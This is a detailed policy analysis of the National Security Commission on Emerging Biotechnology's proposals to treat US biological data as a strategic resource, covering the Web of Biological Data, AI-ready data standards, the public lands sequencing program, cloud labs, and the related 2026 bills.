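# The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's proposals to treat biological data as a strategic resource

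## Why the Commission calls biological data a strategic resource

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, or the Commission) is a temporary body that advises the US Congress on biotechnology and national security. In April 2025 it urged Congress to treat biological data, such as genome sequences and protein structures, as a strategic resource. Its main reason was that developers use this data to train AI models for biology. The Commission argues that the United States needs more data, and needs it better organized, to stay ahead of China. Four of its five data proposals would make data easier to find, combine and produce. The other would tighten the rules that keep sensitive data from China. Much of the difficulty is in doing both at once.

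### The Commission and its report

Congress created the Commission in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defense policy law, for fiscal year 2022. Under the founding text, U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023), the senior member of each party on the House and Senate Armed Services Committees picks two commissioners, one from Congress and one from outside it. The four party leaders of the two chambers each pick one more, for a total of twelve. Commissioners from outside Congress must be recognized experts in biotechnology, its use by policymakers and the military, or national security policy. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, chairs the Commission, and Michelle Rozo, who is not a member of Congress, is vice chair. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) lists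 Senator Alex Padilla and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna as the other commissioners from Congress.

Congress's original instructions to the Commission included looking for ways to share data among government, industry and academia while protecting privacy and security.

The Commission published its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, on April 8, 2025, after more than 1,800 consultations. It makes 49 recommendations in six areas, from regulation to the workforce, and asks for at least $15 billion over five years. The Commission warns that the United States has three years to act or may fall behind China for good. The Commission can only advise, so only Congress or the executive branch can carry out its proposals.

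The Commission itself will soon close. Its founding text gave it 18 months after the final report, which would have closed it in October 2026. Khanna's *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act* (2024) proposed a fixed end date of December 31, 2026, instead. Congress evidently adopted that date by some route, because NSCEB's September newsletter (2026) says the Commission's statutory authority expires that day. The extension was therefore less than three months. NSCEB's February review of its work, *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026), called 2026 "our final year", and the Commission's list of announcements up to early November mentions no further extension.

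### What biological data are, and how a model learns from them

*Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, the part of the Commission's report on data, takes its definition of biological data from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. As quoted there, NIST defines biological data as information, "including associated descriptors", that comes from "the structure, function, or process" of a biological system and has been "measured, collected, or aggregated for analysis".

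The definition covers many kinds of data. A genome sequence records the order of the chemical units in an organism's DNA as a long string written in four letters. A protein structure lists the coordinates of the protein's atoms. A fermentation record tracks a tank in which microbes make something useful, including the strain, temperature, nutrients and amount of product over time. The "associated descriptors" in the definition are what data specialists call metadata, and the other data are often useless without them. Because the definition takes in plants, fungi, bacteria and viruses as well as people, it includes a great deal of data with no privacy implications alongside some that raise serious privacy questions.

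The Commission's example of what such data can do is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does in the body. Biologists had tried for more than 50 years to predict the shape from the chain. The Commission puts the number of possible shapes for a single protein at 10^300, far too many to try one by one.

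A model gets around this by learning from proteins whose shapes scientists have already measured. It takes a protein's chain as input and predicts where the atoms sit. The training software measures how far the prediction is from the measured structure, then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a large collection of proteins. Developers then test the model on proteins they kept out of training. Good results there mean that the model has learned general regularities rather than only memorizing its examples.

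Other biological models are trained more like chatbots. They learn to fill in hidden letters in a DNA or protein sequence, so raw sequences are enough. But a model that predicts how much product a yeast strain will make needs measured yields, which are much harder to get.

AlphaFold was trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures that scientists determined mostly one at a time over decades. Every submission must include detailed metadata and measures of quality. Most biological data are less consistent and less thoroughly documented. One laboratory records sugar in grams per liter and another uses different units and a different name, so someone has to convert the records by hand before pooling them. If a fermentation record leaves out the temperature, a model cannot separate the effect of the strain from the effect of the temperature. It may even fit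 the quirks of one laboratory's instruments and then fail on data from other laboratories.

Published data also leave out many failed experiments, because scientists mostly publish what worked. A model may therefore train on many enzymes that work and very few that don't, which gives it little information about what separates the two. It will then tend to overestimate how well new designs will work. A common entry point and common formats would do little to fix this on their own, since the missing results never left the laboratory. The Commission comes closest to addressing the problem when it asks that AI-ready data, which models can use without long manual cleaning, "include all data controls and outputs".

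### The argument, premise by premise

The Commission's case starts from the claim that data drive biological AI. AlphaFold is good evidence for this, but it is a single, favorable case because its training data covered one kind of object, followed a strict format and had been curated for decades. A living cell's response to a drug is much messier to record, and pooling such records may not help as much. Data are also only one ingredient, and the report's own diagram of future biotechnology puts high-performance computing and automated experiments next to them. AlphaFold, the Commission's best example of the value of data, also shows the value of open data, since it was trained on the Protein Data Bank, which scientists around the world contribute to and anyone can download from.

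The Commission also claims that American data are plentiful but scattered, and it gives two examples. The National Center for Biotechnology Information, part of the National Institutes of Health, runs one of the most comprehensive genomic collections in the world, but its holdings sit in separate databases that weren't designed to be used together. The Joint Genome Institute at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory runs a program that the Commission calls exemplary, but it covers only a subset of data on microbes. These examples are easy to check, but the size of the problem is less certain. The Commission writes that answering one question might take a researcher months, but it doesn't give a worked example.

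The Commission claims that China uses public data from around the world, including the United States, while collecting data at home and closing them to outsiders. It refers to many Chinese Communist Party policies that prioritize collecting and using biological data, but the chapter's text doesn't name them. Such policies are also weaker evidence that China withholds data than a record of refusing to share them would be. The Commission asserts that the imbalance gives China an "asymmetric advantage" but doesn't show that Chinese models are better because of it.

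The Commission concludes from this that the federal government should expand the national stock of biological data, standardize it and protect it. The case for expanding and standardizing is fairly strong. As the Commission points out, combined datasets are often worth more than their parts. But a laboratory that spends weeks preparing its files for others does all the work and gets little of the benefit, so this work tends not to get done unless a public funder pays for it or requires it. NSCEB (2026) reported in August that Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which would use the data, have endorsed bills based on the data proposals, although both stand to gain from them.

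The Commission's argument for guarding biological data is weaker. It objects to China's use of public data and "accordingly" proposes to stop China from obtaining bulk and sensitive data, but these are mostly different datasets. Blocking the transfer of patients' genomes may be wise for other reasons, but it wouldn't reduce China's use of open archives. Closing the archives would hurt American researchers too.

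The argument leads to five recommendations:

- **4.1A:** Congress must give the Department of Energy the authority to build a Web of Biological Data, one place from which researchers can reach high-quality datasets.
- **4.1B:** Congress should authorize NIST to set standards that make US biological data ready for AI.
- **4.1C:** Congress should authorize and fund the Department of the Interior to sequence the organisms on public lands.
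- **4.1D:** Congress should authorize the National Science Foundation to set up a network of cloud labs, automated laboratories that researchers run remotely.
- **4.2A:** Congress must oversee existing policies, and add new ones where warranted, so that China cannot obtain bulk and sensitive US biological data.

Only 4.1A and 4.2A made it into the top-priority list in the report's executive summary. One is about access and the other about control.

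### How far data behave like a resource

NSCEB comes close to comparing biological data to oil when it suggests that biological intellectual property may matter in this century as fossil fuels did in the last. Unlike oil, which is gone once someone burns it, the same genome file can serve many laboratories at once, and supplying another copy costs almost nothing. If a Chinese laboratory downloads an American dataset, the United States still has its copy and loses, at most, a head start.

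Oil also keeps its value in a reserve, whereas a dataset in a locked archive yields nothing until somebody uses it, preferably together with other data. ChinaFile's opinion piece *Closing the U.S. to Chinese Biotech Would Do Far More Harm Than Good* (2022) extends this reasoning across borders, arguing that biotechnology depends more than other high-tech industries on international collaboration, especially between the United States and China. The piece came three years before the Commission's report, and the strength of its argument depends on how much China still shares in return, which the Commission disputes.

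The risk of leaks favors caution, because nobody can recall a copied file. Patients cannot change their genomes as they would a password, and a genome also reveals a good deal about a patient's relatives. A government that wrongly withholds a dataset can release it a year later, losing a year of research, but it cannot take back a dataset it should not have released.

Restricting access to biological data matters most when outsiders could not produce the data themselves. By the Commission's figures, sequencing a human genome cost hundreds of millions of dollars in the early 2000s and now costs less than $1,000. Anyone with a sample of a common soil bacterium can sequence it, so restricting the American copy of its genome would achieve little. But no foreign laboratory can recreate the medical records of a million American patients. Although the label "strategic resource" covers both kinds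 of data, the Commission writes in its detailed proposals that plant genomes from basic research need different controls from medical records or human genomic data.

### The 2026 comparison with China

In June 2026 the Commission returned to its claim about China in *U.S. vs. China*, which compares the two governments' actions and concludes that China "is actively running the NSCEB's playbook" and moving faster. The paper says that China treats biological data as a strategic national resource and that the United States does not yet do so. The Commission had a stake in this view, since it had half a year left to persuade Congress to pass its proposals.

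The Commission's argument depends heavily on its reading of China's 2026 Five-Year Plan, the government's main statement of its priorities. The Commission quotes a directive to "construct a national data resource system" and likens it to its own proposed Web of Biological Data and standards for AI-ready data. In the quoted passage, however, the system is to serve energy, transportation, manufacturing, education and health, with no mention of biology. The passage fits a general policy on data at least as well as a program for biology. The Commission also reports that the plan calls for an internal network of biological data drawn from China's natural resources. Such a network would be much closer to the Commission's proposals, but the Commission paraphrases this part of the plan rather than quoting it.

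The comparison is also uneven because it compares China's plans, which may not have produced working databases, with legislation that Congress has passed or introduced. It does list some existing Chinese institutions, including the China National GeneBank, which is about a decade old. The American column omits the National Center for Biotechnology Information, which the Commission had praised a year earlier.

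In an endnote, the Commission cites an estimate that up to 80% of China's life science research depends on American datasets, and adds that China is building its own network in light of US restrictions on its scientists' access. The estimate supports the complaint that China relies heavily on foreign data. But if China is building the network in response to the restrictions, then the restrictions encourage it to create the national stock of data that the Commission fears. The Commission hardly discusses this drawback in its April report.

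### How much of the program has become law

By the Commission's count, Congress had taken legislative action by January 1, 2026 on 32 provisions that reflect the Commission's recommendations. Of these, 21 had become law and 11 were still pending. The White House had taken executive action on nine recommendations. These numbers cover all of the Commission's work, including defense, manufacturing and the workforce, so they are a poor measure of action on its data proposals.

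By August 1 the number of provisions in law had risen to 26. According to NSCEB, they reflect 25 of its recommendations "either in full or in part", so partial enactment counts the same as full enactment. On biological data, NSCEB's June comparison listed only one provision in law, a section of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026 that prepares biological data for AI within the Defense Department alone. It also listed a related passage in a White House order on AI for science, and bills that members of Congress had introduced that March.

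## A single entry point and common standards for AI-ready data

The Commission's recommendations 4.1A, on the Web of Biological Data (WOBD, or the Web), and 4.1B, on NIST's standards for AI-ready data, deal mainly with making existing data usable. *OSTP Publishes Report on Vision, Needs, and Proposed Actions* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2023) describes an earlier effort with the same aim, the Data for the Bioeconomy Initiative, which President Biden created in September 2022 to give biotechnology developers easier access to high-quality datasets. The White House science office published a report on the initiative in December 2023, but sixteen months later the Commission still found the data scattered.

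### The Web of Biological Data

The July edition of the Commission's full report (NSCEB, 2026) includes a before-and-after diagram. Today a researcher finds each dataset by hand, cleans it and combines it with others, which is slow even within the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). Under the proposal, agencies would generate data to NIST's standards and connect them to the Web, and the researcher would download ready-to-use data. The laboratory that made a dataset would have to clean it, instead of everyone who uses it. That would save a lot of work if fifty groups reused the dataset, but the laboratory's effort would be wasted if nobody did.

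The Web would link to existing databases, host new data and maintain tools for working with both. The tools would include ontologies, agreed vocabularies that let software recognize, for example, that a hepatocyte is a kind of liver cell. NSCEB would admit only standardized datasets, starting with federally funded ones. The Web would build on the Joint Genome Institute's work on microbes by covering more organisms and other kinds of data, such as protein data.

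In the first two years, the Department of Energy would assign a national laboratory to manage the Web. The laboratory would test the system on existing datasets and work with NIST to make them compatible, and the department would report to Congress. The laboratory would start connecting the rest of the government's biological data only after these steps. In its recommendation, the Commission doesn't explain why the Department of Energy should lead rather than the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs NCBI.

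Access would depend on how sensitive the data are. The Commission would settle most of this case by case, but NSCEB offers some basic distinctions:

| Distinction | What it separates | What it means for access |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular or functional | What a biological system is, such as a DNA sequence, from what it does, such as how much enzyme it makes | Similar concerns, with extra care for functional data that give key insights into biology |
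| Human or non-human | Data about people from data about plants, animals, fungi and microbes | Most non-human data are already open, but fermentation conditions or farm yields may be trade secrets |
| Health or non-health (people only) | Medical data from data such as location and demographics | Specific laws protect health data; the rest could be more open unless someone uses them to identify individuals |

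The exception in the last row is a problem for the whole scheme, because whether an age and a county identify someone depends on what other data a user can combine them with, and the Web is meant to make combining data easy. The list, which the Commission calls incomplete, also has no category for dangerous pathogens. Data on them is non-human, so it would fall under the mostly open categories.

### The Web of Biological Data Act

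On June 11, 2026, Senator Young introduced a bill to create the Web, the U.S. Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) is nearly identical. The Senate bill would give the Secretary of Energy 180 days from enactment to choose a national laboratory by competition. The laboratory's director would send Congress a plan within one year, test an initial version on a few types of data within two years, and open an expanded version to US researchers within five.

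The Commission's summaries give different dates. Its press release, *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026), puts the pilot within one year. Its fact sheet, *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026*, allows two years to choose the laboratory and start the pilot. Only the dates in the bill would bind the department, and they are slow compared with the Commission's three-year warning. If Congress had passed the bill on the day Young introduced it, the deadline for opening the Web to researchers would have been June 2031.

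The bill authorizes $340 million over the first three years, including $30 million for research on managing biological data. It authorizes another $80 million a year for two more years, once the laboratory has finished the initial version and reported on it. The total is $500 million, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The authorization ends after five years, when the Web is due to open to researchers in general.

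The bill is less strict about standardization than the recommendation. It sets a standard format only for data that the Web itself hosts, although the laboratory would also work with NIST on formatting more generally. For data in linked databases, the Web would mainly label its quality. This is more realistic than admitting only standardized datasets, but researchers could still find a lot of uncleaned data through the single entry point.

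A bigger weakness is that the director would have no power to make other agencies take part. Within five years the Web must connect to every database that hosts federally funded data, yet the director "may" only negotiate agreements with the agencies that run them. The bill directs the laboratory to work with the National Library of Medicine on compatibility with NCBI. But if NIH delayed, the laboratory could do little except report the delay to Congress.

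The bill keeps the Commission's idea of protecting data according to its sensitivity. It requires tiers of access and regular outside reviews of cybersecurity, and it leaves existing privacy and consent rules in force. It also adds a restriction by country, which the recommendation did not spell out. The laboratory would have to limit access for adversarial countries and for countries that don't share their own data, and the Secretary of Energy would decide which countries those are. The bill doesn't define "United States researchers", so it is unclear whether the term covers a Chinese graduate student in Boston or an American working in Berlin.

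The restriction would do little to protect data that are already open. Anyone can use GenBank, NIH's archive of genetic sequences, so a Chinese laboratory denied access to the Web could go to GenBank directly. The restriction matters more for data that only the Web hosts. The reciprocity condition might also help in negotiations with friendlier governments. According to NSCEB, a House appropriations report encourages the State Department to develop data-sharing agreements with allies, which may include reciprocal sharing of biological data.

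### What would make a dataset AI-ready

For recommendation 4.1B, NSCEB lists six properties that NIST's definition of AI-ready data should include at a minimum. An example makes them easier to judge. Suppose a university laboratory tests how a drug changes gene activity in liver cells. It treats some dishes of cells, leaves others untreated and counts the RNA copies that each gene produces. When the paper comes out, the laboratory follows common practice and deposits the raw sequencing files, a table of counts and a short description of each sample in a public archive at NCBI.

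| Minimum property | The liver-cell dataset | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible with the WOBD | The WOBD has no technical specification yet | Unknown |
| Available through an application programming interface (API), which lets software fetch data directly, within a year of collection | NCBI has APIs, but the laboratory waited for its paper, perhaps two years | Fails on timing |
| Machine-readable metadata that make reuse possible | The form has fields, but the laboratory filled them with its own shorthand for dose and time | Partly meets it |
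| Can be normalized, or put on a common scale, for pooling with other data | Possible, unless the laboratory processed treated and untreated cells in separate batches | Depends on the experiment |
| Includes all controls and outputs | Includes the untreated dishes, but not the failed runs or abandoned doses | Fails |
| Available in raw form | The archive holds the raw files | Passes |

Better formatting would fix only some of this. A curator, or increasingly a language model, can translate a laboratory's shorthand into standard terms years later, but nobody can recover data from a failed run if the laboratory threw them away, or separate a drug's effect from a batch effect if the two coincide completely. A standard would therefore help most by changing what laboratories record and keep.

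Two of the properties are likely to meet resistance. The one-year limit runs from collection, not publication, so a laboratory might have to release data before its paper was ready, and a competitor could publish first. The requirement for raw data raises a privacy problem if the cells came from patients, because raw sequencing files contain pieces of their genomes. Access to such files needs to be restricted, and the six properties don't cover who may use the data.

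The Commission proposes introducing the requirement in two phases. NIST would spend two years defining AI-ready data and testing whether the definition unduly burdens researchers. Over the next three years it would hire staff, complete its cybersecurity frameworks and put the requirement into effect with the funding agencies. Alongside this, the government would amend the Federal Acquisition Regulation, its rulebook for buying goods and services, to require AI-ready data. The rule would apply only to datasets above a size that NIST would set, and agencies could grant exemptions.

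### The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act

The bill includes none of the six properties. The U.S. Senate's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026), which Young introduced in March, requires only that AI-ready datasets be suitable for training AI models and support research in AI and biotechnology. NIST would have two years to work out the details. It would also decide which federally funded research the requirement covers, taking into account the size of the grant and the dataset and the recipient's capability and expertise. Leaving the details to NIST makes sense because a definition that suits protein structures may not suit fermentation records, but Congress would be voting on the requirement without knowing what it would entail.

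The Senate bill would at least let NIST count failed experiments when it judges what a laboratory can produce. These experiments yield "negative data", which fail to support a hypothesis but still add to knowledge. The companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026), omits this provision.

Both versions forbid standards that demand more resources and expertise than recipients have, and both require NIST to work with the National Science Foundation (NSF) to test whether the standards are unduly burdensome. The Senate version requires the test within one year but the standards only by the end of the second, so NIST would have to finish the standards early or test a draft. The agency policies that make the standards compulsory are also due at the end of the second year, which removes the gap the Commission wanted between defining the requirement and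 enforcing it. The House version would allow two years for the test but, unlike the Senate version, would not require NIST to repeat it every two years.

The two versions also differ on who pays. The Senate bill requires each agency's policy to include a way of giving recipients enough federal money to comply, but it authorizes no funds for this. The House bill has no such requirement and replaces the compulsory agency policies with advice that agencies may request from NIST. In its fact sheet, *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act of 2026*, NSCEB promises to minimize the burden but does not estimate what compliance would cost a laboratory. Under either bill, NIST's first cost-benefit analysis would be due at two years, the same deadline as the standards.

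Both versions keep the change to the Federal Acquisition Regulation. That regulation governs contracts, but most federal money for university research comes as grants, which follow separate rules. The agency policies in the Senate version would cover those grants. Under the House bill, the requirement could apply to contractors but not to most academic laboratories.

Both bills would also have NIST set up a public database as "a single point of access", where agencies may publish AI-ready datasets. If Congress passed the Web of Biological Data Act as well, the government would have two entry points, one at NIST and one at a national laboratory, each meant to be the only one. Neither bill mentions the Web, although compatibility with it was on the Commission's list of six properties. Congress could easily avoid this duplication by making the NIST database part of the Web.

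### Where the bills stand and what exists without them

The U.S. Senate referred its Web of Biological Data Act to the Committee on Energy and Natural Resources. The House version went to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. The American Institute of Physics tracker *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) showed no action after introduction as of August. The bills on AI-ready data went to the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee in March.

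Neither proposal appears to be in the next defense authorization act, the usual vehicle for the Commission's ideas. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process*, which lists House amendments, includes neither, and neither is among the main Senate provisions in NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026). Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its session ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The House list includes a bill for a NIST research program on biological measurement, which would cover technical standards for biological data. A separate bill, described in the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9341, AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act*, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for all kinds of federal data.

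One provision on AI-ready biological data is already law, but it covers only the Defense Department. As summarized in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 245*, it calls for tiered security and access controls, protects individual privacy and makes exceptions for national security. The department must also consult researchers and companies to keep its requirements from becoming too burdensome. The Commission wants something similar for the whole government, so the department's experience could give Congress some early evidence of how burdensome such requirements would be.

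In November 2025 the White House also launched the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, a policy memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), Judd (2026) reports that agencies are already mobilizing biological data under such initiatives. Judd warns that without common rules, agencies may recreate the fragmentation they are trying to fix. The Genesis Mission also rests on an executive order, which a later president could revoke.

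A working prototype already uses the Commission's name. NSF's *WOBD* describes an online service built on the agency's Open Knowledge Network, a set of databases that store facts as links, such as a link between a gene and a disease. The service adds descriptions of datasets from dozens of repositories but leaves the data where they are. Users can fill in a search template or ask an AI assistant a question in plain language, which the assistant turns into a database query. One of the three demonstrations pools studies of gene activity in diabetic kidney disease. Another connects environmental samples of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, with research on their toxicity. The third looks for species that could produce terpenes, a family of useful plant compounds.

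The prototype is useful for finding data and relating them to known biology. But it harmonizes only the datasets' descriptions, so it would make the liver-cell dataset easier to find without making it cleaner. None of the three demonstrations involves training a model. NSF also doesn't describe any vetting of users or tiers of access, so the prototype is a poor test of how the Web would handle sensitive data.

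### One central resource or a federated system

The main dispute over design is whether to gather the data in one place or leave them with the agencies. The Commission calls the Web a "comprehensive central biological data infrastructure", and the bill's term is "centralized data resource". But the bill allows either approach, since the Web could host data itself or provide access to existing databases. The laboratory would largely make that choice.

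Judd prefers a federated system, in which agencies keep their data and their own security rules while a shared interface lets researchers search across all of them. The memo proposes a pilot at the Department of Energy and suggests Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which has the Joint Genome Institute and a supercomputing center. Part of the argument is political, since agencies are more likely to take part if they don't have to hand over their data. This matters more because the bill gives the director no power to compel them.

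The other part concerns security, because a central store gives an attacker a single target. Combining datasets can also create risks that none of them poses alone. A research file might omit a patient's name but list their age, county and rare diagnosis next to their genome. A local news story about someone of that age with that diagnosis could reveal the name. Judd warns that combined data could also help someone reconstruct dangerous features of a pathogen.

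Federation reduces the risk of one break-in exposing all the data more than it reduces the risks of combining datasets. A thief who broke into one agency's system would not get everything. But the shared interface lets users query datasets together, so a user with valid credentials could make the same connections as in a central store. Managed access protects against this by keeping most data open and putting conditions on the sensitive remainder, and a central system could use it as well.

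Judd would set three levels of access under a single agreement for all agencies. For most data, users would only have to click to accept the terms. For data with moderate risks, they would have to prove that they work at a recognized research institution or company. The most sensitive data would come with extra conditions, such as privacy training and ethics approval for identifiable human genomes. This would spare researchers a lot of paperwork. Judd says someone studying microbial diversity may currently have to deal with ten or more databases, each with its own formats and approval process.

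The memo's main model is All of Us, an NIH program that has enrolled more than 750,000 people. Before giving a researcher access to its Controlled Tier, the program checks the researcher's institution and requires ethics training and a signed agreement. Researchers analyze the sensitive data on the program's cloud platform and cannot download them. Judd also points to UK Biobank, which links the genomes, health records and scans of 500,000 participants. Researchers around the world have used it for more than 18,000 publications.

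UK Biobank is good evidence that well-organized data get used. It is weaker evidence that the Web's data would be, because UK Biobank collected its data from volunteers for a single project, while the Web would have to join datasets that different agencies collected for different purposes, often under different consent terms. Judd doesn't examine either biobank's security record or the cost of its controls, so the memo doesn't establish how safe or affordable the model is. The memo does offer one discouraging precedent for mandates, since NSF already requires data management plans as a condition of its awards and this hasn't ended the fragmentation.

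Keeping data on a secure platform also makes AI training harder. Training a large model requires many passes over the data on powerful chips, so if developers can't copy the data to their own computers, the government has to provide the computing power. Judd would draw on the national laboratories for this. The platform's operators would also need to check each model before releasing it, because models can memorize parts of their training data, which could include a patient's genome.

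## Producing new data from public lands and automated laboratories

Recommendations 4.1C and 4.1D would produce new data, whereas the Web and the NIST standards would mostly help researchers use existing data. Sequencing the organisms on public lands would record which genes they carry, and automated laboratories could measure what those genes do. AI models can learn from both kinds of data, but the evidence so far suggests that measurements of what genes do are scarcer.

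### The Sequencing Public Lands Initiative

NSCEB sees gaps in American data on health care, agriculture and biomanufacturing, and a particular need for data on animals, plants, fungi and microbes. Federal agencies sequence what their own missions require, so nobody has made a full catalog of the life on federal land. Collecting non-human genomes also avoids most of the privacy problems of patient data.

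The Commission argues that people can borrow solutions that organisms have evolved, and gives the example of penicillin, which a fungus makes to survive. A closer example comes from Yellowstone, one of the parks the Commission mentions. A bacterium from the park's hot springs produces the heat-resistant enzyme that made PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, practical. But researchers found that enzyme by growing the bacterium and testing its proteins, years before anyone could sequence a whole genome.

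The initiative would begin with a two-year phase in five national parks, which the Interior Department would choose by competition. It would judge each park on four things:

- an inventory of its known species and their rarity
- a plan for sampling and sequencing, with advice from experts on the region's organisms
- plans for public education and for giving recent graduates work through local public universities
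- research questions from scientists that are specific to the park

The department would then add 20 parks. In the last phase, it would extend the work to land run by the Bureau of Land Management, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the Forest Service.

The White House took up the idea three months after the Commission's report. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan called on agencies to explore a whole-genome sequencing program for life on federal lands, partly to help train biological AI models. The plan set no budget or deadline, and a call to explore the program commits agencies to very little.

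### From a park to a database

A team that wants to sequence a salamander from Great Smoky Mountains National Park, another of the Commission's examples, needs a research permit from the park and, if the species is endangered, one under the Endangered Species Act. The team clips a piece of the salamander's tail and freezes it quickly, because DNA breaks up in warm tissue and the best sequencing methods need long, intact strands. A museum keeps some of the tissue so that later researchers can check the species or repeat the work.

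A long-read sequencer produces a huge number of overlapping DNA fragments, each often tens of thousands of letters long, because no machine reads a whole chromosome from end to end. Assembly software joins the fragments where they overlap. Repeated stretches make this hard, since a fragment from one repeat could fit in many places. Salamander genomes are full of repeats, and many are ten or more times as long as the human genome. The Commission's figure of less than $1,000 for a human genome is therefore a poor guide to the cost of sequencing a salamander's. The human price is also lower because a finished human reference genome already exists, and most wild species lack one.

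Other software then marks the likely genes, largely by comparing them with known genes in other species. The team adds metadata such as the species, tissue, date, habitat and sequencing method, and uploads everything to a database. A model can then learn from the salamander's sequences, but the labels on its genes are mostly educated guesses based on older data, and nobody has tested what its proteins do.

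### America's Living Library Act

The U.S. Senate's *America's Living Library Act* (2026) would make the initiative a pilot program under the U.S. Geological Survey, the Interior Department's science agency. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill of the same name (2026) has the same provisions. Members introduced both on March 5, 2026, although *America's Living Library Act Would Collect Genomic Information from Animals, Plants, Fungi* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) gives the year as 2025.

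| | Recommendation 4.1C | The Act |
|---|---|---|
| First five parks | A two-year phase to set up the systems | Selection within 180 days of enactment |
| Next 20 parks | After the first phase | Selection within two years |
| Other federal land | A full third phase | Only an outline of how the program could expand |
| Tribes | Consultation with the Assistant Secretary for Indian Affairs at every step | Consultation with tribes under existing law |
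| Home of the data | The Web | A public database, with money for storage at NCBI |

The Act leaves little time to learn from the first five parks. The Geological Survey's first review of its methods is due after three years, a year after the deadline for choosing the next 20 parks. The Act authorizes work only in national parks, and only for ten years, although NSCEB's fact sheet describes a project that would "eventually expand to all public lands".

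The authorizations total $300 million over fiscal years 2027 to 2031. The Geological Survey would get $177 million for sequencing and management. Another $73 million would go to storing samples at the Smithsonian and the Department of Agriculture, and $50 million to storing data at NCBI. Stored tissue lets researchers sequence a specimen again with better machines, or run experiments based on what they find in its genome.

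The bill bases tribal consultation on the section of historic preservation law that requires agencies to consider how their projects affect historic sites. That section is better suited to physical work, such as digging a trench, than to publishing genomes. The bill doesn't require a tribe's consent or give tribes control over the data or a share of the profits from a discovery.

### A public database that China can read

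Both versions of the bill would make the genomes public, including the raw long-read data, the assemblies and the metadata. The Geological Survey would withhold personal information and sensitive locations, such as the exact coordinates of a collection site. Withholding coordinates would make it harder for poachers to find a rare plant or salamander, but it would also make the data less useful to modelers, who use coordinates to connect a genome to local temperature, rainfall and soil. The agency could partly solve this problem by publishing the conditions at each site along with a rough location.

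The bill is much stricter about physical samples. It bars anyone from sending or lending them abroad and requires all storage and laboratory processing to take place in the United States. The Smithsonian, for example, could not lend a beetle to a specialist in Canada. But the export ban protects less than it appears to. A laboratory in Shanghai could download a published genome and order synthetic copies of any gene in it, which is all it would need for many uses in biotechnology.

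The bill's main answer to Chinese competition is a head start for American developers. Within 180 days, the department must give Congress a plan for letting those who build or test AI models use the data before public release. Only organizations formed under US law would qualify, and they could not be owned or controlled by a "foreign entity of concern", a term that covers Chinese companies. The House text has the same rule. British universities would therefore have to wait for the public release, as Chinese ones would. Neither version sets the length of the head start, which determines how much it is worth.

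Access might not stay free, either. The three-year report must include recommendations on a subscription model for the database, with fees based on an organization's size and use. Fees would help pay for the database after 2031, but charging them fits poorly with the bill's promise of a "publicly available" resource.

The bill requires officials to screen samples for pathogens and to keep hazardous microbes in a separate collection with controlled access. It is less clear whether the department can withhold those microbes' genomes, because the bill's explicit exceptions to publication cover personal information and locations but not dangerous sequences. A general clause on "access safeguards" might allow the department to withhold such sequences, but Congress could easily add an explicit exception.

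### The attempt to use the defense bill

In June 2026 Representative Bice tried to attach the Act to the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. Her proposal, reproduced in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* (2026), copies the bill. The committee decides which amendments the House may vote on. Its July list has no entry under Bice or the Act's other House sponsors, Khanna and Jake Auchincloss, so the Act apparently never reached the floor.

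The House passed the defense bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with a Senate version that had passed only in committee.

The two chambers have to agree on one text, and their negotiators can add provisions that neither chamber voted on. This gives the Act another chance to pass before the session ends, though a national parks program that falls under four House committees is an odd fit for a defense law. Being in the NDAA could also cut the project short, because one amendment on the July list would end any pilot program in the law within two years, and the Living Library is formally a pilot program. If both the amendment and the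 Act became law, the project would stop at about the time it chose its next 20 parks.

### What a cloud lab does

A researcher who wants to compare 500 versions of an enzyme could send a cloud lab written instructions saying how much of each ingredient to mix, how warm to keep the mixture and when to measure the result. Software turns these into commands for the machines. Robots then pipette the ingredients into plates with hundreds of tiny wells and move the plates between incubators and measuring instruments. The researcher downloads the results without visiting the lab.

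Automated laboratories produce data that suits AI training because their machines repeat the same steps and log what they do. The log can include the temperatures and failed runs that people often leave out of published data. But someone still has to release the data, and the Commission's three phases for the network don't require users to do so. Rules on AI-ready data might cover users with federal grants, but they wouldn't cover a company that paid for its own experiments.

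Several companies already run cloud labs. NSCEB argues that the cost of building, staffing and using them keeps many researchers out, and that a public network would bring economies of scale. Those economies depend on keeping the machines busy. Automation is worthwhile when a laboratory runs thousands of similar tests, but an unusual experiment may take longer to program than to do by hand.

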